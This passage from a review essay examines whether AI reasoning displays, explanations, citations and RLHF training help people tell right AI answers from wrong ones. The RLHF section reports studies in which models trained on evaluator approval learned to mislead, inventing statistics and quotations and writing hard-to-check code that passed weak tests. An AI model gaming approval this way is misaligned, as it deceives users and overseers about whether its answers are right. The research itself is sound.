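Naiseh and colleagues (2023) came closer to that question by studying 41 physicians and pharmacists who made decisions about chemotherapy prescriptions with advice from an AI system. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the participants were more inclined to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them identify wrong advice. Professional knowledge evidently did not prevent explanations from encouraging acceptance, but the study had no non-expert group, so it cannot show whether that knowledge reduced the effect. Naiseh and colleagues compared kinds of explanation, such as similar past cases and descriptions of what would have changed the advice, but did not isolate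 a surface cue.

They also observed that "long and redundant explanations make participants skip them". In an earlier study, the same team found that clinicians skipped explanations that seemed redundant, complex or irrelevant, and sometimes consulted an explanation only to confirm what they already thought. Length may therefore affect busy professionals differently, because a long explanation they don't read can neither impress them nor help them notice an error.

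Among these studies, Gaube and colleagues (2023) came closest to comparing experts with novices. They showed X-rays to 106 radiologists and to 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who had no specialist training in radiology. Marks on the image explained the advice. With these marks, the non-radiologists made more accurate diagnoses (p = .042), but the radiologists did not improve significantly (p = .12). The marks had no meaningful effect on either group's confidence in their diagnoses.

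The radiologists may not have needed help finding the abnormality. But a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other do not show that the groups differed. The less specialised group were also doctors, who know far more about chests than patients do. A mark on an X-ray points to evidence, so it is more like a checkable detail than a surface cue.

A more recent experiment with conversational AI also shows that trust can change while performance does not. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 22 general practitioners with at least two years of clinical experience each diagnose lung conditions in 40 cases using an AI system. The system was wrong more often in some blocks of cases than in others, and it presented its explanations as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text.

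The format affected how much the doctors trusted the system and how long they took, but it had no significant effect on their accuracy. The doctors gave highlighted text the highest trust ratings, although Chu and colleagues had predicted it would seem the least credible. Decision trees required the least mental effort.

The doctors chose the right diagnosis in 97.5 per cent of cases when the AI was more reliable and 95.5 per cent when it was less so. They made so few mistakes that any format had little room to help or harm them. They also had up to 90 seconds with each patient's records before they saw the AI's advice, so many may already have reached a diagnosis. An untrained comparison group would have shown whether the doctors' knowledge kept them accurate. On harder cases, or with the advice on screen from the start, the format the doctors trusted most might have led them to accept more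 wrong advice.

### Persuasive wording and educated readers

Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, came closer to manipulating a surface cue, but did not measure participants' subject knowledge. In this exploratory study, 52 people rated short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine and AI, drafted with help from GPT-4. Half of the paragraphs contained persuasive phrases such as "millions of people", "experts recommend" or "don't wait". The paragraphs also varied in whether and where they carried a disclaimer.

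Persuasive phrases did not increase trust, which averaged 3.90 on a five-point scale with them and 3.97 without them. A rough calculation that treats all 378 ratings as independent puts the effect between −0.24 and 0.10, so a large increase is unlikely.

Todkar suggests that the participants were technically literate and recognised the phrases as promotional. That is possible, but the survey asked only about age, gender and education. Most participants had a master's degree, which doesn't show how much they knew about finance, medicine or AI. The study also had no novice group for comparison, and less educated readers might have responded the same way. Appeals to popularity, authority and urgency also differ from confident tone, since an advertiser can tell people to hurry without claiming to be certain.

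Todkar also reports that some people took disclaimers as a sign of honesty. One participant said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. The ratings provide little support for this as a general effect. Participants rated the disclaimer's influence on them at an average of 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, and between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one, so many were evidently not rating the effect of a disclaimer they had read.

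### Measures of expertise and surface cues compared

None of these studies both established what people knew about the subject and varied an answer's length, fluency or confident tone without changing its content.

| Study | Measure of expertise | Non-expert group | Surface cue isolated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Aji | Master's degree, not matched to the questions | Crowd workers | No, longer answers could contain more information | Graduates penalised errors more, but also favoured length more on helpfulness |
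| Xu and colleagues | Degree and work experience in the subject | Crowd workers, on different questions | No | Experts cited accuracy and completeness more, and crowd workers conciseness |
| Sachdeva and colleagues | Degree in the subject | None | No | Experts preferred GPT-4's answers to human ones in 80.7% of cases |
| Jones and colleagues | Self-rating, 3% "Advanced" | Most participants | No | Self-rated expertise did not predict resistance |
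| Naiseh and colleagues, reviewed by Rosenbacke and colleagues | Professional practice | None | No | Explanations raised acceptance but did not help clinicians spot wrong advice |
| Gaube and colleagues, in the same review | Medical speciality | Doctors from other specialities | No, marks on X-rays | Marks helped non-radiologists, with no clear benefit for radiologists |
| Chu and colleagues | Professional practice | None | No, format varied | Format changed trust but not accuracy |
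| Todkar | General education only | None | No, persuasive phrases varied | Persuasive phrases did not raise trust |

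## Reasoning displays that inform and displays that persuade

The explanations in Naiseh and colleagues' study persuaded clinicians without helping them spot wrong advice. A reasoning display informs readers if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones, and merely persuades them if it makes them accept more of both. This depends on the display's effect on readers, not its designers' intent, so a company could add a display to make its product more transparent and end up only making it more convincing.

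Suppose readers who see only an AI system's answers accept 60 per cent of the right ones and 40 per cent of the wrong ones. A company tests two reasoning displays. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that half of the answers are right.

| | Answer only | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | 40% | 55% | 30% |
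| Discernment | 20 points | 20 points | 40 points |
| Acceptance of all answers | 50% | 65% | 50% |
| Accurate judgments | 60% | 60% | 70% |

Display A persuades and Display B informs. If the company measured only overall acceptance, it would conclude that A worked and B did nothing.

A display can also both inform and persuade. If acceptance of right answers rose to 85 per cent and acceptance of wrong ones to 50 per cent, discernment would reach 35 points, but readers would also accept more wrong answers.

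Whether a display informs or persuades also depends on the reader and the answer. A proof may inform a mathematician but only persuade someone without mathematical training. A display can inform without containing much reasoning. In the simulation by Steyvers and colleagues, wording matched to the model's internal confidence helped readers.

### What AI products show

Reasoning models write intermediate text before they answer, but users of the leading commercial products mostly do not see it. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show a summary instead. The reasoning model DeepSeek R1 makes the raw text available. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) adds that a smaller model may write the summary, and that users sometimes see only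 a status label such as "planning" or "evaluating".

Programmers who use the models directly may see even less. In the tests in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra returned its reasoning in encrypted form, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did not show its reasoning.

A summary of a model's reasoning can leave out the parts that would make a reader cautious. Palod and colleagues reproduce R1's trace for a calculus problem, which includes a doubt about whether the rule being used always holds, followed by a check. GPT-4o mini's summary gives the rule and the result but omits the doubt. R1's answer was right, but a summary of a wrong answer could omit a similar doubt that was never resolved.

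A valid proof establishes its conclusion even if the model reached that conclusion in some other way. Critics often object that a trace may not reflect how the model reached its answer, but this matters less to someone who wants to know whether the answer is right than to someone who wants to understand the model.

### Traces, summaries and paired arguments

Palod and colleagues compared the main kinds of display on problems that readers could rarely solve. They recruited 125 high-school graduates online and gave each one eight mathematics, physics and chemistry questions from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. R1 had answered four correctly and four wrongly. Participants judged whether each answer was right and earned 25 cents for each accurate judgment. They had some school knowledge of the subjects, which the researchers did not test, but were novices at this level of difficulty.

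Each participant saw one of five displays: the answer alone, R1's raw trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation of why the answer was right, or paired arguments for and against it. Another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the explanations and paired arguments afterwards. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published acceptance rates. A lower criterion means participants were more inclined to accept answers, whether right or wrong.

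| | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Discernment | Criterion c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points | −0.22 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points | −0.42 |
| Paired arguments | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points | −0.19 |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points | −0.39 |

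In Palod and colleagues' results, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones with any of the four displays than with the answer alone, and they did as well with raw traces as with paired arguments. These results don't support the researchers' conclusion that only paired arguments improved this ability. People also accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with both the summary and the paired arguments, although Palod and colleagues describe paired arguments as the only display with this effect.

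Readers who saw paired arguments accepted wrong answers least often, and their general willingness to accept answers was almost unchanged. Those who read a raw trace accepted wrong answers as often as people who saw no reasoning, and gained only by accepting more right ones. The one-sided explanation came closest to mere persuasion, since it led readers to accept more wrong answers as well as more right ones, though the increase was larger for right answers.

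All of these differences could be due to chance. Each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, so people accepted only about seven fewer wrong answers with paired arguments than with the answer alone. A rough calculation that treats all judgments as independent puts the gain in discernment between −5 and 34 points for paired arguments and between −4 and 34 for raw traces. A larger study could find that both displays inform people or that neither does.

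The texts also differed in length. Summaries and one-sided explanations were limited to 250 words and paired arguments to 500, while the traces had no limit. If paired arguments do help, it may be partly because people spend longer reading them.

Participants also said that 83.0 per cent of the one-sided explanations helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with only 56.5 per cent of the raw traces. Yet the one-sided explanations came from a model that had no part in producing the answers. People who found a trace helpful accepted more of the answers than those who did not (86.7 against 35.6 per cent), but judged fewer of the answers accurately (55.8 against 66.7 per cent).

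The feeling of understanding was therefore associated with acceptance rather than accuracy. We cannot tell whether the feeling or the acceptance came first, because people who have already decided that an answer is right may judge its trace more favorably. A company that chose its displays by asking users what they found helpful would still have picked the one-sided explanation.

### Presence and length

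Chen and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning shown in their hiring experiment, which makes it a good test of whether readers respond to the length of a reasoning display or to its presence. Each of the 752 participants judged 40 invented candidates. About 61 per cent reported some hiring experience, but it was of little use because a formula determined which candidates were the right choices.

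For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had the same ratings for education and experience and the same ten past decisions to learn from. For the other 20, participants also had a personality rating, which they knew the AI lacked. One group saw only a spinning icon with the words "AI is thinking", another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. The table shows how often participants' final decisions matched the AI's.

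| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same information as the AI | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| More information than the AI | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |

Participants sensibly agreed with the AI less once they knew more than it did, but the drop was smaller among those who saw reasoning. Agreement fell by 11.5 points without reasoning, 8.7 with brief reasoning and 9.0 with extensive reasoning. Extensive reasoning multiplied the odds of agreement by about 1.2 in the first half of the experiment and 1.3 in the second. Participants seem to have given the reasoning about as much weight when they knew it ignored the most important factor as when it did not.

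Two more paragraphs of reasoning made no detectable difference, so the cue is more likely to be the presence of reasoning than its length. Lack and colleagues cite research in which a supposed explanation with random content raised trust. But the brief version in Chen and colleagues' experiment contained a real argument. In one example, the AI recommended against a candidate because the company had already turned down someone with the same experience and a better education. Readers may have found that argument convincing and needed no others. To show that the presence of reasoning alone is enough, the researchers would have needed a fourth group who read a paragraph with no relevant reason.

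The group without reasoning also saw an icon showing that the AI was thinking, similar to the status labels in some products. This group agreed with the AI least, so such a label is probably less persuasive than a summary. It may still be more persuasive than no label, but the study had no group without the icon for comparison.

Chen and colleagues' participants read an edited version of the AI's reasoning, though the paper presents its results as a warning about revealing AI reasoning. The researchers had a language model turn Gemini's reasoning into three reasons that supported its decision. For the brief version, they told the model to state a clear decision and not to say that the case was difficult. The resulting text was therefore closer to Palod and colleagues' one-sided explanation than to a raw trace that keeps its expressions of uncertainty. It may also be fairly close to what many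 products show.

Chen and colleagues did not report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations, so we also cannot tell how much the reasoning informed people and how much it persuaded them. The smaller gain in accuracy from the extra rating suggests that some of the additional agreement was with wrong recommendations.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help more than explanations do. They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong 13 times, and people ended up agreeing with it in nine of those cases. The people who avoided its mistakes had often checked a source. For example, one participant was asked how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the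 number doubled on each square. ChatGPT had the size of the board wrong, and the participant noticed only after checking.

In the main experiment, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight two-option questions with help from an invented AI system called Theta, which was right half the time. Its responses came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The questions were about odd facts, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot test had answered correctly, so most participants were probably novices on most of them.

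| | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had chosen questions on which the wrong answer sounded more plausible. Explanations raised acceptance of both, and more so for right answers. But a rough calculation puts the change in discernment between −3 and 16 points, so explanations may not have informed people at all. Sources raised discernment by about 16 points (interval 6 to 26).

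Adding an explanation to the sources raised acceptance of right answers by 6.5 points and of wrong answers by 8.7. This is the pattern of Display A. An explanation may satisfy readers who would otherwise have looked further, though developers often treat explanations and sources as serving the same purpose.

Participants who saw only an explanation rated the justification for right answers at 5.52 on a seven-point scale and for wrong answers at 5.51. When the answer was wrong, an explanation also cut the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3 to 27.6 per cent. In experiments by Scharrer and colleagues, easy science texts similarly made readers less inclined to consult an expert.

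Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, so the sources could not inform them. The figures below are calculated from the accuracy Kim and colleagues report for each kind of response.

| | Acceptance of right answers | Acceptance of wrong answers | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sources shown | 72.7% | 80.5% | −7.8 points |
| Sources shown but not opened | 74.8% | 75.8% | −1.0 point |
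| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 63.0% | 18.7 points |

People chose whether to open the links, and those who did may have been more careful in general, so the result in the last row cannot be attributed entirely to the links. Even these people accepted most of the wrong answers. Far fewer people seem to check in everyday use. Lack and colleagues cite under 1 per cent as the share of people who click through from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results.

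Links can also make an answer seem more credible to people who don't open them. Several participants wrote that sources made Theta more credible, and 29 said they had gone against its answer because it gave none. Relying on links in this way did no harm in the experiment, where the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate. It would do more harm if a system attached impressive links to every answer, including the wrong ones.

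Other research on sources has measured trust, which can change independently of reliance. *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) found that showing supporting passages raised trust more than other kinds of explanation did, but only for factual or technical questions. By contrast, *PaperTrail* (2026) found that an interface that matched each claim in an answer to evidence from research papers lowered trust in the language model without significantly changing how much people relied on it. Neither result shows whether readers became better at recognising wrong answers.

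Three of Theta's twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation was contradictory and 83.3 per cent when it was consistent.

The contradictions arose by chance and affected only three questions, which may have been easier in other ways. None of the right answers had a contradictory explanation, so we don't know whether a contradiction would have made people doubt those too. But contradictions are useful to novices, who can notice them without knowing the subject. Editing AI explanations to remove contradictions would improve the prose but also take away one of the few warnings that novices can use.

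### What each display asks of its reader

Readers can use a display of reasoning steps only if they can recognise a false one. This should favour experts, but only when the mistake appears in the display. If the system left out something important, there is no false step to find. Park and colleagues found that people who missed a planted error trusted the system almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning.

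Some researchers have given reasoning displays to domain experts, though few of their experiments can separate informing from persuading:

- *Tutors.* *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experienced tutors with people recruited online who had not worked as tutors. Written reasoning made participants less likely to reject right suggestions but also less likely to reject wrong ones. The novices followed the AI more, while the tutors sometimes rejected good advice. These findings do not show whether the written reasoning itself had less influence on the tutors.
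- *Radiologists.* *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* describes a randomised experiment with 101 radiologists, who saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. It compared overall accuracy, which can rise when doctors accept more right advice even if they also accept more wrong advice.
- *Radiologists and other doctors.* The X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, published as *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave doctors only correct advice. The marks on the images may have helped the non-radiologists see the problem, or just convinced them to accept the diagnosis, and either would have raised their accuracy.
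- *Clinicians given biased advice.* *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate. Visual explanations did not remove the effect.

To check an answer against its sources, a reader must open them, understand them and judge whether they support the answer. A novice can easily do this when the source is a reference page that gives the population of Brazil. It is much harder when the source is a clinical trial whose patients differ from the patient in question, and an expert should have a clear advantage there.

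The best evidence on how experts respond to cited sources comes from *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026). The study tested 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries, 43 of whom had finished their specialist training. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answers with citations to guidelines, textbooks or case reports. The physicians rated whether each source supported the AI's answer, whatever they thought of that answer, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent.

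When most of the physicians who rated an AI answer found a source that supported it, the answer was right 92.9 per cent of the time, compared with 65.8 per cent otherwise. Answers with support were therefore more likely to be right, and the physicians were more likely to accept them. When a physician had first answered wrongly and the AI was right, the physician switched to the AI's answer in 76.9 per cent of cases if they saw support and 34.0 per cent if they did not.

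The same habit misled them when the AI was wrong. Specialist physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases when they saw no support for the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 cases when they thought a source supported the AI's answer, even though they had the evidence in front of them.

The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign support at random. A physician who already found the AI's answer tempting may have read its sources generously, so the sources may not have changed her mind. The experiment also had no version of the system without citations and no group of novices, so it does not show how much the citations helped overall or whether expertise gave any protection.

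Providing sources may not keep experts from trusting an AI too much. *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) reports that physicians are unlikely to adopt an AI system's conclusions without transparent justification. That demand is reasonable, but physicians who are given a justification may then check the conclusions less carefully.

Readers seem to need the least knowledge to use paired arguments, because the display supplies objections that a novice could not think of. GPT-5's explanations of the LSAT questions, which discussed every option, may have helped students for a similar reason. But the reader still has to tell a real objection from an empty one. R1 had solved the calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer listed only mistakes that someone might make, such as forgetting to divide by two. A mathematician would see that the solution contained none of them and might take the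 weak objections as a sign that the answer was right, but to a novice the mathematics on both sides would look similar.

An expert also has an opinion before she reads the arguments. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that people who judge a debate between AI systems usually already have beliefs about the answer, and may favour the side that agrees with them. This does little harm when the expert is right, but when she is wrong, paired arguments give her reasons to reject a correct answer.

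Palod and colleagues found weak evidence that paired arguments suit novices better. When participants said they could not solve a problem, they judged 56.7 per cent of answers accurately with paired arguments and 46.7 per cent with the answer alone. When they said they knew the solution immediately, the figures were 61.5 and 80.0 per cent. Perhaps the arguments against a right answer made them doubt what they knew. But claiming to know a solution is a weak measure of expertise. Few participants can have known the solutions to problems this hard, so the difference between the second pair of figures could easily be due to chance.

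Nobody seems to have tested paired arguments on domain experts. Chanda and colleagues' method would suit such a test because it records what each physician thought before seeing the AI's answer. Researchers could then count how often physicians corrected a mistake after reading paired arguments and how often they abandoned a right answer.

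## What happens when models are trained on evaluators' approval

The reasoning a model displays can become persuasive without anyone intending it. Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of the models' answers, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If those people favour polished explanations, training will make the models' explanations more polished.

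### From comparisons to rewards

In RLHF, evaluators see two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use many of these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer evaluators prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its original behaviour. The reward model replaces the evaluators at this stage because there are too many answers for people to read.

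A simplified formula shows how a surface cue gets into the score:

reward = a × correctness as perceived + b × surface cue

In this invented example, an evaluator who half remembers school physics judges answers to the question about the two carts. Perceived correctness and polish each range from 0 to 1, a is 2, and b is 1.

| | Correctness as perceived | Polish | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, plain | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
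| Wrong answer, polished | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Right answer, polished | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The evaluator leans towards the right answer on its merits, but the wrong answer scores 0.3 higher overall. Under the standard formula for turning scores into choices, the wrong answer would win about 57 per cent of comparisons.

Evaluators score answers highest when they are both correct and polished, so training rewards correctness as well as polish. But when the model cannot produce a correct answer, only polish can raise the score. The model will therefore learn to polish every answer, and polish will no longer help readers tell right answers from wrong ones.

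The cue can also affect the first term of the formula, since evaluators miss more errors in assertive answers. A reward model may also learn to favour a cue that evaluators never cared about. If the answers they preferred were longer because they contained more useful facts, the reward model could learn to reward length instead. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, point out that many reward functions can explain the same set of choices, however many choices there are.

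### Length in early reward models

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. They trained a small model, Llama-7B, on three sets of preferences. To separate the effect of length from other effects, they grouped answers by length into 20-token bands and measured how much the reward rose within each band.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
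|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Crowd workers | Upvotes on technical answers | Generated automatically |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

On the WebGPT questions, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. About 2 per cent did not, but that figure is rough because few answers from before training were as long as those from after it. When Singhal and colleagues used a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model, which kept the lengths closer together, the share not due to length rose to 15 per cent.

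The crowd workers preferred the longer answer only slightly more often than chance, and WebGPT workers often cited conciseness in the written reasons that Xu and colleagues analysed. Yet the reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward model learned little from most of the examples, and that in most of those it learned with confidence, evaluators had preferred the longer answer. A slight preference for length among evaluators can therefore become a strong pressure towards longer answers in training.

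The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only length. The resulting model's answers beat the original model's in 56 per cent of WebGPT comparisons, almost as often as after training with the ordinary reward (58 per cent). But the judges were language models, which may favour longer answers. The length-only training also seems to have improved the answers in other ways, because they did better than even longer answers chosen by taking the longest of eight samples from the original model.

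This experiment shows that training can favour a surface cue, in this case length. The researchers did not measure whether the longer answers were right, so the experiment does not show that length misled anyone.

More recent work suggests that reward models still overvalue surface features. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that models trained to predict preferences disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4 per cent of comparisons designed to isolate such features. It traced the problem partly to training data in which one response in each pair tended to have more of these features than the other. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model's preferences correlated with length at 0.34 before the researchers began their own training.

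### Wrong answers that pass inspection

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training a model on evaluators' approval makes its wrong answers harder to catch. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a coding problem.

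The researchers trained the question-answering model with two rewards. The specialised one came from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the general one came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous models. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model for that task. They had seen that evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available.

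People then judged outputs for 250 questions in each task, without knowing whether the model had produced them before or after training. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten minutes for each program. The table's figures for accepting wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| | Questions, specialised reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
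|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Acceptance of wrong outputs | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose, but the models barely became more accurate. If accuracy had not changed at all, the figures would imply that evaluators approved about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong outputs per hundred in the three columns. They would also have approved about 5 fewer right outputs per hundred in the first column and about as many as before in the others. If evaluators had only become more lenient, they would have approved more right outputs too, so the training seems to have made them worse at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

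When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of evaluators' approval, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. So the problem came from the choice of reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

Training changed the content of the model's explanations as well as their wording. The trained model's explanations included invented statistics and quotations that seemed relevant, and its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. The original model's arguments sometimes began by supporting one option and ended by supporting the other. Training made these contradictions, which even novices can notice, less common.

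The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated structure. The two tests ignored style, so they didn't reward poor readability. But evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, which the wrong programs often passed.

The 35 evaluators of the passages were native English speakers recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, and most said they were teachers, writers, editors or college students. They were skilled readers, but they had only three minutes, which was too short to read the whole passage. The ten evaluators of the programs were computer science or electronic engineering students who had used Python, so they arguably had some domain expertise. Nine of them made more errors after the model was trained, although on average they spent slightly longer on each program. Wen and colleagues did not compare more and less capable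 evaluators, so we do not know whether greater expertise or more time would have reduced the effect.

The models were also small and are now old. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from a later experiment, in which approval rose while honesty fell. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of responses received the highest satisfaction rating, a rise of 48 per cent. But in the Marketplace test, the responses also contained more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and statements that were true but misleading. Vague wording is almost the opposite of a confident tone, so training on approval does not always make a model sound more confident.

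Approval may be an even weaker signal when a question has no factual answer. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often form a preference on the spot from cues in the context, especially on questions of value. When the researchers removed the least consistent evaluators from existing data, the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of prompts.

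### Scoring answers at equal length

Developers can try to remove the effect of length from the score afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a baseline model's. They estimated how often GPT-4 Turbo would have preferred the model's answers if they had been as long as the baseline's.

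To estimate this, they fitted a statistical model to the judge's past choices:

log-odds of winning = model quality + effect of length difference + effect of the request

They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. Suppose the three terms add up to 0.9, of which length contributes 0.6. The model would win 71 per cent of comparisons. Removing the length term would lower the total to 0.3 and the win rate to 57 per cent.

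The correction made the test much harder to game. With the original scoring, a version of GPT-4 won 22.9 per cent of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3 per cent when told to give as much detail as possible. With the corrected scoring, those figures were 41.9 and 51.6 per cent. The corrected ranking of models also correlated more closely with the Chatbot Arena ranking (0.98 instead of 0.94), though the evidence for this improvement was borderline (p = .07).

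Chatbot Arena records what people prefer, however, and Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that its users may focus on surface features too. Closer agreement with Chatbot Arena therefore does not show that the corrected test is a better measure of whether answers are right. The correction also does not adjust for confident tone or fluency, although the same method could include a term for any cue that developers can measure.

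Adjusting for length can also remove too much. An AI answer about a drug might be longer because it includes a warning for people with kidney disease. If evaluators tend to prefer the longer answers in the data because of such warnings, the statistical model will attribute at least part of that preference to length and subtract it.

### Penalising one cue at a time

Penalising length during training can also make a model express more confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, with an ordinary reward and with penalties for length. The largest penalty cut the average response from 204 tokens to 170. But the model's expressed confidence in its answers rose from 0.80 to 0.84 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56 to 41 per cent. Its confidence also became a worse guide to whether it was right (the AUC fell from 0.72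 to 0.65).

Training with the ordinary reward barely changed confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, because hedges take up space, and that reward models give higher scores to the more confident wording that results. In the formula, setting b to zero for length doesn't change b for confident tone, so the model can still raise its score by sounding confident. Accuracy may also have fallen partly because shorter answers left less room for useful reasoning.

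A developer who checked only length would have considered this penalty a success. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published attempts to correct biases of this kind, and none gave enough evidence that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere or overcorrecting. They recommend training a model with the corrected reward and then measuring the length, confidence, flattery and correctness of its answers.

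*Patterning in Practice* (2026) illustrates overcorrection. It tested reward models on pairs of right and wrong answers, in which the more elaborate answer is right in the easy pairs and wrong in the hard pairs. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the right answer.

| | Easy pairs | Normal pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 87.6% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Correction for several surface features | 74.0% | 68.7% | 54.3% |
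| Correction for length only | 46.3% | 66.7% | 72.0% |

Without a correction, the reward model usually preferred the more elaborate answer, even when that answer was wrong. The broader correction weakened this preference, and the correction for length alone reversed it. Neither correction improved average accuracy over the three kinds of pair. They mainly changed which style of wrong answer the model could prefer. The length-only result comes from a single run.

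A better aim might be to stop length from outweighing correctness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) sets this narrower goal for mathematics problems. Length may affect a reward model's scores, but verbosity alone should not make a wrong answer score higher than a correct one.

### Training for checkability

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, changed what the reward model had to learn. A large model, the prover, solved school mathematics problems, and a much smaller model, the verifier, judged its solutions. The prover got the highest reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in its helpful role and with wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the solutions from earlier rounds, using the known answers to label which were correct, and repeated the process.

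Training against a sneaky prover should make the verifier rely less on surface cues. If the sneaky prover can write as fluently and confidently as the helpful one, fluency and confidence no longer predict which solution is right. The sneaky prover also keeps supplying polished but wrong solutions, which may be too rare in ordinary preference data.

Kirchner and colleagues gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, to see whether the solutions were also easier for people to check. Training the prover only for correctness made its solutions long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them less accurately. When it was trained to write checkable solutions, the contractors became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could judge the helpful prover's solutions about as well as those of the original model, which solved fewer problems.

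But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than the one trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and suggest that a second model could then turn the hard-to-read working into a clear justification. That might avoid the loss, but readers would again see an explanation written after the answer.

The method works only where developers know the right answers, at least during training. The experiment used one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, whose solutions usually contain everything a reader needs to check them. An answer about a drug could be easy to follow but leave out an interaction, and both a small verifier and a patient could miss the omission.

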